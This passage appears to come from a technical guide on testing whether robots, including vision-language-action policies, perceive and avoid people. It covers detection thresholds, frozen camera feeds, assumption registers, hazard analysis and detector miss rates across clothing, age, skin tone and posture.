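Adding "person" to the list fixes the problem only if the training images for that class resemble what the robot's cameras will show. A camera above a packing table may capture a sleeve and four fingers but never a face. Perfect information about objects does not make up for missing information about the person. Zhou and colleagues gave one planner the exact positions of all objects but no information about the person, and it succeeded in 48 per cent of episodes. A planner that also received the person's position and the current sub-goal succeeded in 99 per cent. Part of that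 gap arose because the first planner had no information about which steps the person had already done, so the gap does not measure collisions alone.

When a robot mislabels a person, the person tends to do things the labeled object couldn't. An engineer can search the log for objects labeled as boxes that move when no gripper is holding them, change size from one image to the next, or have labels that alternate between classes, as the pedestrian's did in Tempe.

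### Confidence thresholds

A detector proposes many candidate objects in each image and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every candidate below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it discards a hand that scores 0.45, and the planner receives the same input as it would for an empty table.

Engineers have a good reason to set the threshold high. At ten images a second, falsely detecting a hand in one image out of 1,000 would stop the robot needlessly 36 times an hour. Raising the threshold, or requiring a detection in three images in a row, prevents these stops but also makes the robot miss more real hands. If the detector has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding a hand in each image, it finds the hand in all of the first three images only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

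Assuming that misses are independent can also mislead a tester, because the glove, the lighting and the posture hardly change between images. If all the misses come from the 30 per cent of workers who wear dark gloves, the detector misses those workers every time. A tester who assumed independence would calculate the probability of ten misses in a row, which would leave a hand undetected for a whole second, as 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

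Detectors also remove duplicates. When two candidate detections overlap heavily, the detector keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other. If it does this regardless of class, it can delete the detection of a person's forearm because it overlaps a higher-scoring detection of the box they are carrying.

To diagnose these failures, engineers need a log of candidate detections from before the software discards any. If the log shows a series of candidates scoring around 0.4 while a hand is visible in the video, the detector responded to the hand and later software discarded the result. Lowering the threshold might then help, though it would cause more false stops. If the log shows no candidates while the hand is visible, changing the threshold won't fix the problem.

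### Tracks that end while the person is still there

A tracker can't predict a person's position indefinitely, so it deletes the track after a set number of images without a detection. Suppose the packing robot's tracker allows ten such images, or one second, and a raised box lid hides the worker's hand for 1.8 seconds. For the last 0.8 seconds, the robot's world model contains no hand. A robot arm moving at half a metre a second covers 40 centimetres in that time.

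Keeping the track also has a drawback. A hand that can move at 2 metres a second could be up to a metre from its last known position after half a second, which on most tables means it could be anywhere. A robot that took this into account would have to stop almost every time a hand went out of sight. Deleting the track lets the robot keep working, but the robot then acts as if the hidden person isn't there.

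A vision-language-action model (VLA) may keep no record of where people were. The version of π0.5 that Song and colleagues trained receives no earlier images, so a hand disappears from its input as soon as a lid hides it. The worker's upper arm may still be visible, and the network could learn to retreat from it, but only if the demonstrations included moments when the arm was visible and the hand was hidden.

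A person's track normally ends at the edge of a packing table, so one that ends in the middle is suspicious. An engineer can count these endings in the tracker's log and check the video for each one. The count also includes tracks that end for other reasons, such as a change of class or a contact.

### People who are expected to stand still or give way

Even if the planner has the person's correct position, it still needs an assumption about where the person will be next. The simplest assumption is that people stay where they are. Suppose the worker's hand is half a metre from the path of the arm, and the arm needs 0.6 seconds to get past. If the hand stays still, the gap is comfortable. If the hand is moving towards the path at a metre a second, it reaches the path after half a second, 0.1 seconds before the arm has passed.

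*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests this assumption with objects. It compares safety filters, programs that correct a VLA's motions to keep the arm away from obstacles. One filter, based on the design of an earlier one, records an obstacle's true position at the start of the task and never updates it. In the test, obstacles move in a straight line between two points over 30 control steps. They are slower than the arm, so a competent filter should be able to avoid them, but fast enough that it has to update their positions at every step. A human hand is harder to avoid because it can speed up or turn at any moment.

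A robot can also come to assume that people will move out of the way, even if nobody wrote that assumption down. If people in the training recordings stepped back whenever the arm came close, a prediction model fitted to them will predict that the next person will step back too. A policy trained on the same recordings may learn that it is harmless to keep moving. That policy will fail around somebody who is looking the other way or cannot step back. Song and colleagues guarded against this by having the robot's operator pull back whenever a collision was about to happen.

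Engineers can check a pipeline for both assumptions by comparing each predicted position with the person's actual position a second later. Ordinary errors scatter in all directions, but if the person's hand is regularly closer to the robot arm than predicted, the planner is relying on people to stay put or withdraw. A VLA doesn't output predictions of the person's position, so the tester has to use a dummy arm that keeps moving toward the robot.

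### Frozen and late images

When a camera or its connection fails, a robot may keep receiving the last image from before the fault. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a frozen image and a black one. They fine-tuned π0.5 and a later version of GR00T on simulated tasks with household objects, then froze or blacked out either the scene camera, which overlooks the workspace, or the wrist camera. The table gives the percentage of 450 runs in which the robot completed its task. In these runs, the fault was present from the start and the network still received the robot's arm position.

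| Camera input | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Scene camera black | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Measurements of contact and force matter more for people's safety. On one group of these tasks, the robot was touching an object other than its target in 1.4 per cent of time steps when π0.5's wrist camera image was black, and in 19.5 per cent when it was frozen. Forces above 100 newtons lasting at least a quarter of a second occurred in none of the runs with a black image and in 36 per cent of those with a frozen one. The force figures include contact between parts of the robot itself.

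The timing helps explain the difference. A black image can change the motion at once, while a frozen image is an ordinary picture of an earlier moment. With a frozen wrist camera, both policies commanded almost exactly the same directions as in undisturbed runs for the first second. By 2.5 to 4 seconds, the directions were almost unrelated to those in undisturbed runs.

None of these scenes contained a person, so the study did not measure the danger to people. But if the cameras over a packing table froze while the table was empty, their images would not show a hand that arrived afterwards, and the robot might appear to be working normally for about a second.

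The team repeated the comparison on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block into a bowl. Running π0.5, the arm succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, in nine with the scene camera black and in five with it frozen. It failed every trial with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have. In simulation, freezing a camera drove the joints closer to their limits, but the real arm did not show this effect consistently, and ten trials per condition is a small sample.

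Training a policy on faulty images does not make it safe around people. Suh and colleagues replaced a camera's image with a black one in 20 per cent of the training samples, and π0.5's success rate with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent. However, in another setting, with a frozen wrist camera and no information about the arm's own position, this kind of training raised unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent of time steps. If a robot works near people, it is better to have it stop when a camera fails than to train it to carry on.

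A frozen feed is easy to detect if somebody looks for it. Sensor noise changes some pixels from one image to the next, so a working camera hardly ever delivers two identical images in a row. A delayed feed is harder to notice because its images keep changing. Engineers can measure the delay by putting a running clock in front of the camera and comparing the time shown in each image with the time when the robot uses it.

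Even a VLA that is working properly acts on slightly old images. Song and colleagues' robot made four movements between one set of images and the next. At the pace of the recordings, those movements would take 0.4 seconds, which is long enough for a fast-moving hand to reach the robot's arms.

### Zones and modes set for normal production

Engineers draw a robot's zones around the places where people stand during normal work. At the packing table, a laser scanner might cover the worker's side but not the space behind the arms, since nobody needs to be there while the robot is packing. If the robot is still in production mode when a technician leans in from behind to free a jammed box, its world model contains an empty space where the technician's head is, even though every sensor is working correctly.

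A learned policy can have the same gap. The people in Song and colleagues' demonstrations worked at a table in front of the robot or at another table to the side, and the central camera points forward. Someone reaching in from behind might appear only in the wrist cameras, in a position the demonstrations do not include.

The deaths during inspection and maintenance described earlier did not involve VLAs, but learned policies may add to the risk of a robot starting unexpectedly. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60 per cent of the incidents. A robot running the bread-storing policy described above can stand still for up to four minutes until somebody points at a container. A technician could easily think it was switched off, and raising a hand over the containers might start it moving.

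To find this problem, a tester can compare the robot's record of its modes with the maintenance records. If somebody did a job within reach of the arms while the robot was in production mode, the zones do not match how people use the cell. Asking the cleaners and technicians where they put their hands will reveal cases that are not in any record.

### A person in the network but not in the motion

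Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a network already trained on general images and text, so its internal activations may well change when a hand is in view. Fine-tuning on data without people doesn't train the model to move the robot's arm differently when they do. An engineer could then detect the hand from the activations even as the robot's arm hits it.

The closest evidence concerns the weight of objects. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) trained probes on the activations of seven VLAs. Using the activations for the objects' names, the probes identified the heavier of two objects about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Six VLAs then carried out 23 simulated tasks with containers that had become heavier, as though someone had filled them. Either the picture or the instruction indicated the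 change. Most of the VLAs lifted the heavy containers much as they had lifted the light ones, and succeeded less often. Three did change their motion, but in response to the altered wording or pixels rather than the weight.

Weight is only a loose comparison for the presence of people, because these networks represented weight only weakly and a hand is far easier to see. But the simulator in which the VLAs learned these tasks gave all objects the same density, so a full mug never weighed more than an empty one, and the VLAs had no opportunity to learn to lift it differently. Similarly, demonstrations recorded without people give a policy no opportunity to learn to move differently near a hand.

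Common ways of looking inside a network can give false reassurance. Engineers often display attention, the weight a network gives to each part of an image, as a coloured map. A bright patch over a hand suggests that the robot is taking the hand into account. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that makes a VLA's motion depend more on the object it is meant to handle. When the researchers hid the object, the internal state that produces the action changed more with the method than without it. Attention on the object was nearly the same with and without the method, so an attention map would not have shown the difference.

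Probes have a similar weakness. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) warns that a probe can predict the state of a scene accurately on ordinary recordings and still respond weakly when an experimenter changes that state on purpose. At the packing table, a probe for hands might be responding to the worker's half-filled box, which is on the table whenever she is there. A tester should therefore hide the hand from the network and judge by the arm's motion instead of the probe. If the arm takes the same path as before, the hand was not affecting that path.

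The policy's own scores are not a dependable warning either. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether the scores that simulated robots gave to possible moves predicted collisions as the robots followed written directions through buildings. On a scale where 1 means that every risky decision ranks above every safe one and 0.5 is no better than guessing, signals from the policies ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. Depth measurements did better, at 0.759 to 0.832 on one set of routes. The robot's recent movements reached 0.862 to 0.981, largely because a robot already stuck against an obstacle tends to press into it again. Recent movements therefore cannot warn of the first contact in a new position, which is the contact that injures a person's hand.

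## Writing the assumptions down and turning them into tests

Testers need a list of the robot's assumptions to find a false one before the arm hits somebody's hand, rather than from a log afterwards. An assumption register is a table with one row for each statement about people that must be true for the robot's behaviour to be safe. Each statement should be specific enough to test. For example, a tester can check "Whenever a hand is in zone 2, at least one of the robot's cameras shows it" by putting a dummy hand behind a raised box lid and looking at the images. "The robot works safely near people" is too vague to include, because no particular observation would prove it wrong.

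Most rows come from the operating domain, the training data, an analysis of each of the robot's actions, and the people who will be near it.

### The stated operating domain

Manufacturers normally state the conditions their robot is meant for. *Using simulation*, the University of York's guidance on testing robots that work beside people, describes these conditions as a set of parameters, each with an acceptable range. For the packing robot, they might be one trained adult, standing at the front of the table, in normal indoor lighting. Each of these limits is an assumption about people that the robot does not enforce. For example, a colleague may well lean in to help when orders pile up. The guidance advises developers to document and monitor conditions outside these ranges, so the entry for "one person at a time" should also state who or what would notice a second person. If nothing and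 nobody would, the only safeguard is a rule that people may not follow.

A domain usually describes where people stand better than what they do. Zhou and colleagues sort human activity around a robot into four kinds, which they don't claim are exhaustive but which can help suggest further rows. At the packing table, the worker might hold out a stapler for the robot to take (cueing), put an item into the robot's box herself (contribution), pick up the item the robot is reaching for (interruption), or fill her own box alongside the robot (co-presence). Interruptions depend on timing, so their simulator can trigger one based on the gripper's position. A tester at a real table should also time interruptions by the gripper's position, because a dummy hand that comes in at fixed times would mostly miss the dangerous moment.

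### Auditing the training data

The audit should establish how many demonstrations contain a person, in which postures and doing what. For many datasets the number may be close to zero, because the people who recorded them tried to keep bodies out of the picture. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes, with a protocol that treats "teleoperator in camera view" as a common mistake to prevent. In *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), reviewers rejected demonstrations that showed large intrusions of a human body. *RoboMIND* (2024) lists eight quality criteria, including jerky movement and failed placement, but none for whether a person was present. These rules make sense for teaching a robot to handle objects, but an auditor who receives only the finished dataset can't tell whether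 people never came near the robot or somebody deleted the recordings in which they did. The auditor should therefore ask for the rejection rules and, if they still exist, the rejected recordings.

Testers will probably have to assemble the audit themselves. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one kind of after-the-fact check on labelled robot data as under-explored, and that check looks for instructions that do not match the motion rather than for people.

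A workable audit starts by running a low-threshold person detector over every camera stream used to train the policy. Streams left out of training don't count. Song and colleagues recorded five streams but trained their policies on three, so the robot could not have learned from a gesture captured only by the camera on the person's head.

The detector will miss some sleeves and fingertips, so somebody has to watch a sample of the recordings in which it found nobody. If 300 randomly chosen recordings contain no person, the share that do is probably below 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent the chance of drawing 300 without a person would be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In a dataset of 76,000, that could still leave about 760 recordings with a person in them. The calculation also requires the sample to be spread across scenes. Khazatsky and colleagues' collectors typically recorded up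 to 100 demonstrations in a scene before moving on, so 300 recordings could come from just three of the 564 scenes and reveal little about the rest.

For each entry, the auditor then notes which parts of the body are visible, where the person came from, what they were doing and how the robot's operator responded. The auditor also notes the timing of these actions. In an early version of one of Song and colleagues' tasks, the person always pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained policy began to move before the gesture appeared. Varying the delay fixed this. An auditor who had noted the delays could have spotted the problem before anyone trained the policy.

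Suppose the packing robot's maker used 400 demonstrations, 180 of them with a person, and the auditor counts 540 times that someone reaches into the workspace. Every reach is by one person with bare hands, from the front. The operator pulled the robot's arms back in 525 cases and held them still in 15. Gloves, second people and approaches from behind each get a row because the count for each is zero. Without a test, nobody has grounds to expect the policy to succeed in those cases, although it may still work, since learned behaviour sometimes carries over to people who look different. Pretraining data that the maker cannot inspect doesn't provide those grounds either.

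### An STPA pass over each action

Unlike the audit, which covers what the robot saw, STPA starts from what the robot can do. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage applies the method to a robot that takes a component from an operator's hands. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong moment, or end it too early or too late. For "grab component", one dangerous case is grabbing before the operator has let go.

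Lesage distinguishes the context of an unsafe action, which is the real state of the world, from the controller's belief about that state, which belongs among the causes. In the example, the context is that the operator is still holding the component. The row for the register is the belief that would make grabbing it look safe, which is that a component in the handover position is free to take.

A VLA outputs only small movements and has no named control actions, so the analysts have to divide its motion into stretches they can name, such as crossing zone 2, closing the gripper, releasing an item, retreating, waiting, and restarting after a stop. Asking four questions about each of these six actions gives 24 questions, which a small team can work through in a day or so. Retreating is the action most likely to surprise them. The policy learned to pull back from the worker's hand, but pulling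 back also swings the arm's elbow into the space behind it, which is safe only if nobody is standing there.

Lesage warns that the method has no criterion for when the list of unsafe actions is complete, and that working through every combination of action and cause makes the analysis unmanageably large. The register will therefore have gaps, and an automated search in simulation can find some of them.

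### The people who clean, repair and walk past

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in its Technical Manual which indicate that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during assembly, installation, testing, programming and maintenance. An OSHA directive adds cleaning and inspection, and notes that the person who frees jams must sometimes be near the robot. These accidents may not be the great majority, but non-routine work takes up few hours, so the risk per hour can still be high. If technicians spent 2 hours of a 40-hour week in the cell and half of all accidents happened in those hours, an hour of maintenance would be 19 times as dangerous as an hour of production. The packing demonstrations are also unlikely to include anyone cleaning or repairing the robot.

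OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. The control system relied on the assumption that a clear beam meant nobody was in the way. A cleaner who knew that wiping the reflector restarts the robot could have quickly warned the engineers.

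OSHA recommends including the affected workers in the risk assessment and identifying every task in the job. An interviewer will learn more from "What did you do the last time it jammed?" than from "What is the procedure for a jam?" OSHA also wants a separate assessment for each application, even where the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway. A register applies only to one table in one building, so a buyer shouldn't accept a copy from another site.

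### A register for the packing table

| Assumption | Where it comes from | What would make it false | What the robot would then do | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one camera shows any hand in zone 2 | STPA: crossing zone 2 | A raised lid hides the hand | Cross at full speed | Place a dummy hand behind the lid and compare the arm's path with and without it |
| Hands look like those in the demonstrations | Data audit: bare hands only | Dark gloves | Retreat late or not at all | Repeat one reach with every glove the site issues |
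| Only one person reaches in at a time | Operating domain | A colleague helps out | Retreat from one hand into the other | Send in two dummy arms at varied intervals |
| Nobody is behind the arms | Technicians; STPA: retreating | A technician frees a jammed box | Swing an elbow into the technician's head | Put a dummy behind the arms while a dummy hand enters from the front |
| A person in the way will withdraw | Data audit: people always withdrew | The worker looks away, or her sleeve catches | Return before the hand has gone | Leave the dummy hand in place for a minute |
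| Nobody is holding the item the robot grips | STPA: closing the gripper | The worker picks up the same stapler | Close on her fingers | Move a dummy hand to the item when the gripper is 10 cm away |
| The images are current | STPA: crossing zone 2 | A camera feed freezes | Move as if the table had not changed | Freeze each feed, then send in a dummy hand |
| A clear scanner signal means nobody is within reach | Cleaners | A cleaner wipes the scanner window from the side | Restart with the cleaner's arm in reach | Act out the cleaning job with a dummy arm |

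Before running a test, the tester has to define failure as something measurable. The University of York guidance turns "the operator is close to an active welder" into a condition a computer can check: the operator is less than 1 metre from the welder, and the welder is on. It recommends conditions that count too many dangerous moments rather than too few. For the packing table, the condition might be that an arm comes within 20 centimetres of the dummy while moving faster than 0.1 metres a second. The tester has to justify any such limit. Zhou and colleagues use 10 centimetres and say that no standard prescribes it.

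The measurements also have to be frequent enough. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second towards an arm moving at half a metre a second towards it, the gap between them shrinks by 25 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A system that checks ten times a second could miss the whole approach, while at 100 checks a second the gap would shrink by only 2.5 centimetres between readings.

### Which rows to test first

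To rank the rows, the team first sorts them into three classes by the worst injury that is realistically possible: death or permanent injury, an injury that needs treatment, or a bruise. It then estimates how many times a year each triggering condition will occur, including the times the robot copes with it. Finally, it checks whether another safeguard would still work if the assumption were false. If none would, the row moves up one class, or to the head of the top class if it is already there. Within a class, rows with the most frequent triggering conditions come first.

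Many risk assessments rank hazards by multiplying a severity score by a frequency. If a bruise scores 1 and a death scores 10, a bruise that could happen 10,000 times a year gets a total of 10,000 and outranks a death that could happen 50 times a year, which gets 500. Sorting by severity first keeps the death above the bruise.

Checking whether another safeguard would catch a failure can change the order in which assumptions are tested more than their frequencies do. If one entry in ten involves a dark glove, the packing table has 8,000 gloved entries a year. Suppose the policy fails to retreat in one of every 100, and the joint sensors that should stop the arm on contact fail in one of every 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen together about once in 12 years. If the second safeguard is instead a hand detector whose training images also contained no dark gloves, it could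 fail on the same occasions as the policy, up to 80 times a year.

By the same reasoning, a camera freeze that happens twice a year can rank above the gloves. If the robot's only other safeguard is a person detector that uses the same camera, the row for current images moves up a class, while the row for gloves stays where it is as long as the joint sensors work. The technician behind the arms ranks first, because a blow to the head could kill and the scanner does not cover that side.

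Some triggering conditions will have unknown frequencies, and their rows should rank as if the conditions were common until somebody has counted. A row with a blank frequency tends to end up at the bottom, where it may never be tested.

### How registers go wrong

Sometimes only the robot's builders contribute to the register. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, Huck (2024) observes that hazard analysis still relies largely on human reasoning, experience and checklists, and that analysts often overlook hazards that arise from interactions between components. He adds that one cannot assume people will behave as expected, yet builders know best how they expect people to behave. Two signs of this fault are that the source column lists only documents and engineers, and that every row concerns packing and none mentions a jam, a mop or a visitor. A quick check is to show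 the register to a cleaner and ask what is missing.

A register can also be limited to what the sensors report. The entry "The detector reports no person in zone 2" is about the detector rather than the people, so it stays true when the detector misses a hand. You can spot this fault in the last column, where every test consists of reading the robot's own log. The remedy is to rewrite each row as a statement about the table and the people around it, and to check it with a separate camera or a tape measure.

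The easiest fault to miss is a register that nobody has updated since the last retraining. OSHA advises reviewing the risk assessment after any change to the application. But retraining may change neither the hardware nor the code, so it may not trigger a company's usual change procedure. Suppose the maker adds 50 demonstrations of a new product, all recorded with nobody at the table. The robot looks the same and packs better, but every test result in the register came from the old policy.

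This fault shows up when the version in the register differs from the one on the robot. OSHA mentions checksums, short numbers computed from a file, as a quick way to see whether safety settings have changed since the last inspection. A tester can likewise record, with each result, the checksum of the file that holds the network's internal numbers. If the checksum has changed, the team should repeat every test whose outcome depends on the policy. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but retraining can change a network's response to any image, including images unrelated to the new product.

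## Measuring which people the sensors and detectors miss

Several rows of the packing robot's register depend on whether its sensors and software detect the worker at all. Testers can check those rows before testing any motion. With the arms switched off, they can use real people instead of dummies, so they can quickly try many workers, gloves and postures. They should repeat the test with the arms parked in different positions, because an arm can block a camera's view.

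This kind of test works for any component that reports a person or an object, such as the detector in a pipeline or a scanner in the safety layer. A VLA with no separate detector doesn't report what it detects, so testers can check only whether its cameras show the person.

### Counting people and entries

Researchers usually calculate a detector's miss rate per frame (camera image). They count every visible person in every frame and report the fraction the detector failed to find. But the robot needs to detect a worker every time she enters its workspace, so a tester should count an entry as missed if the detector has not found her by a deadline that leaves the robot time to stop.

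The time available to detect a person depends on how far they are from the robot, how fast they move and how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose a hand moving at 2 metres a second enters the monitored zone 1.2 metres from the nearest robot arm, so it reaches the arm in 0.6 seconds. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds from detection to standstill, the detector has 0.2 seconds to find the hand, or two images at ten images a second. A detector that finds the hand in the third image and every later one could have a low miss rate per frame and still detect every entry too late. Testers should measure the time from when the hand crosses the edge of the zone to the first detection the robot acts on, and report the slowest entries as well as the average. They should use a separate device, such as a light beam, to record when the hand crosses.

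Testers should also report results for each person, because a low overall miss rate can hide someone whom the detector usually misses. If 20 workers each reach in 20 times and the detector misses 16 of the 400 entries, the overall miss rate is 4 per cent. But if all 16 missed entries belong to the same worker, the detector misses that worker four times out of five.

Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, counted both the dangerous moments and the whole events that tracking software missed. They added simulated, stationary robots to public videos of pedestrians filmed from above. Each robot was supposed to stop when a pedestrian came within half a metre. An event was an unbroken period in which one pedestrian was that close to one robot, and the robot missed it if it never stopped during that period.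 In one scene, with the best of three methods for locating pedestrians, the software missed 57 per cent of the dangerous moments and 45 per cent of the events (806 of 1,778).

Events lasted 2.8 video samples on average. If the misses had been independent, the software would have missed an event of that length only about 20 per cent of the time (0.567²·⁸ ≈ 0.20). Variation in event length explains part of the difference, but the misses also seem to have come in runs. The time to first detection matters because even the event count gave credit to a robot that stopped at the last moment.

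Taiwo and Ekechi also split the 57 percentage points by cause. Moments when the software had no position for the pedestrian accounted for 33 points, and moments when it had a wrong position accounted for 24. A better detector would help with the first group, and better distance estimates would help with the second. The detector, which had no special training for elevated cameras, found 43 per cent of the pedestrians in this scene and 26 per cent in another. In a quick trial on an almost vertical view, it found 9 per cent. Many packing robots have a camera directly above the table, so a buyer should ask whether the detector's published results come from that angle. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) reports results by distance for several detectors retrained for the view from an industrial crane.

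### Misses that come together

Suppose a detector misses a hand in 5 per cent of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing it in ten frames in a row, or one second, would be

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³.

At the packing table's 80,000 entries a year, a hand would go undetected for its first second about once in 130 million years.

Now suppose the misses cluster, as they did with the dark gloves in the earlier example, and the detector never finds the hand in 4 per cent of situations. In all other situations it misses about 1 per cent of frames at random. The miss rate per frame is still 5 per cent. If s is the share of situations the detector never gets right and q is its miss rate in the others, the probability of n misses in a row is

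P(n) = s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With s = 0.04 and q ≈ 0.01, the second term soon becomes negligible:

| Misses in a row | If frames are independent | If 4 per cent of situations are never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 25 |

In a shift with 320 entries, the robot would fail to detect the hand about 13 times. A faster camera would not help, because the extra images would show the same dark glove.

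Testers can tell which case they are closer to by checking the frames that immediately follow a miss. If misses are independent, the detector also misses about 5 per cent of those frames. In the second case, it misses about 80 per cent. Real detectors usually fall in between, because a worker who turns her wrist may become detectable halfway through an entry.

The same problem affects software that acts only after several detections. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a sign detector of this kind, which misses a sign when a series of images contains too few detections. If a robot requires three detections in five images, and each image independently has a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the robot would overlook about one hand in 860. With the 4 per cent of hopeless situations, it would still overlook one hand in 25.

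Misses clustered in tests of a mobile factory robot that projects a line of light in front of itself and uses a camera to look for breaks in the line. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports tests with body parts, tools and factory components, each turned in four directions. The system failed to detect the object in fewer than 5 per cent of trials, but most of those failures happened outside the region where it works best. A foot outside that region might therefore go undetected for as long as it stays there.

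### Clothing and light

Some of the most detailed clothing tests concern cars. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' outfits. The table gives the average reduction in speed, in per cent, for two of the cars with low beams:

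| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided it in all but one run. Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore them. The Honda had previously earned the institute's second-highest rating for night-time braking, in a test where the dummies always wore black shirts and blue trousers.

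The effect of clothing also depends on the light level. At 10 lux the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, but at 20 lux it slowed more for black clothes. A tester who tried every outfit at one light level, and then one outfit at every light level, could miss a dangerous combination.

*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes a newer test in which four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions with a dummy, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. In daylight, the cars avoided 95 per cent of collisions, and a high-visibility outfit did not make them worse at avoiding collisions. At night, the outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The technology has clearly improved, so the figures for the 2023 models will soon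 be out of date, but the problem with clothing remains.

These percentages don't apply to a robot arm, which moves more slowly, senses people from closer up and may use different sensors. The tests also measured braking, so they don't show whether a car's sensors missed the dummy or its software discarded the detection. Two findings do carry over to robots: clothing chosen to make people visible to other people can make them less visible to a machine, and products differ enormously. The first matters in workplaces because *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists high-visibility clothing among the protective measures around mobile robots. A site that requires vests should test its robots with those vests, in the darkest and brightest lighting people work in.

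### Age, body size and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, then compared how often the detectors missed each group. These are the average miss rates in per cent:

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
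| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Over day and night together, the average miss rate was 43.9 per cent for children and 23.8 per cent for adults. Even the detector with the lowest miss rate for adults, 5 per cent, missed 27 per cent of the children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to find because they take up less of the image. Only 591 of the 20,115 people in their data were children, but the gap was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

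Industrial workplaces covered by ISO 10218 admit only working adults, so the figures for children matter most for robots in shops or hospitals. But if detectors miss children because children appear smaller in the image, they could also miss a short adult, a crouching technician, or a hand with nothing else in view.

Average miss rates by skin tone differed by less than half a percentage point, day and night combined. Three of the four general object detectors missed people with light skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while the four pedestrian detectors showed no significant difference. Other research has found worse detection of darker-skinned people, including a study cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues that found lower precision for them in low light. This mixed evidence from streets may not apply well to hands, because clothes cover most of a pedestrian, whereas a bare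 hand over a packing table is almost entirely skin. The detector's developers may also have used a narrow range of hands. Testers should include people with different skin tones and test each person's hands against the table's actual surface, since contrast with the background may matter as much as skin tone.

### Posture, hidden joints and carried objects

A larger follow-up, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), studied posture by running eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people more often when their legs were together, their arms were straight or the camera saw them from the side. Missing people from the side is especially worrying for cars, because that is how a person crossing the road usually appears.

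Miss rates rose most for people with hidden lower-body joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the ALFNet detector's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for those with a visible one. For wrists, the difference was about 14 points. When an ankle is hidden, a car or another person often blocks much of the body, so the hidden ankle itself may not have caused the misses. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to use a street detector at a packing table, where the table hides the worker's ankles all day.

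Carried objects can hide the wrist and change the body's outline, and they contributed to the accidents in Goseong and Tempe. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used bent elbows as a rough sign that somebody was holding or handling something, and found that detectors missed those people less often. This is only weak reassurance, because they did not label the objects. The test at the packing table should include a worker carrying a flat box that covers her chest and one whose hand is inside a box.

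Testers need to measure miss rates at the robot's real settings, because a rate measured at one confidence threshold doesn't show how many people the robot will miss at another. In the same study, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased one detector's miss rate from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent, and ALFNet's from 7.2 to 60.6 per cent.

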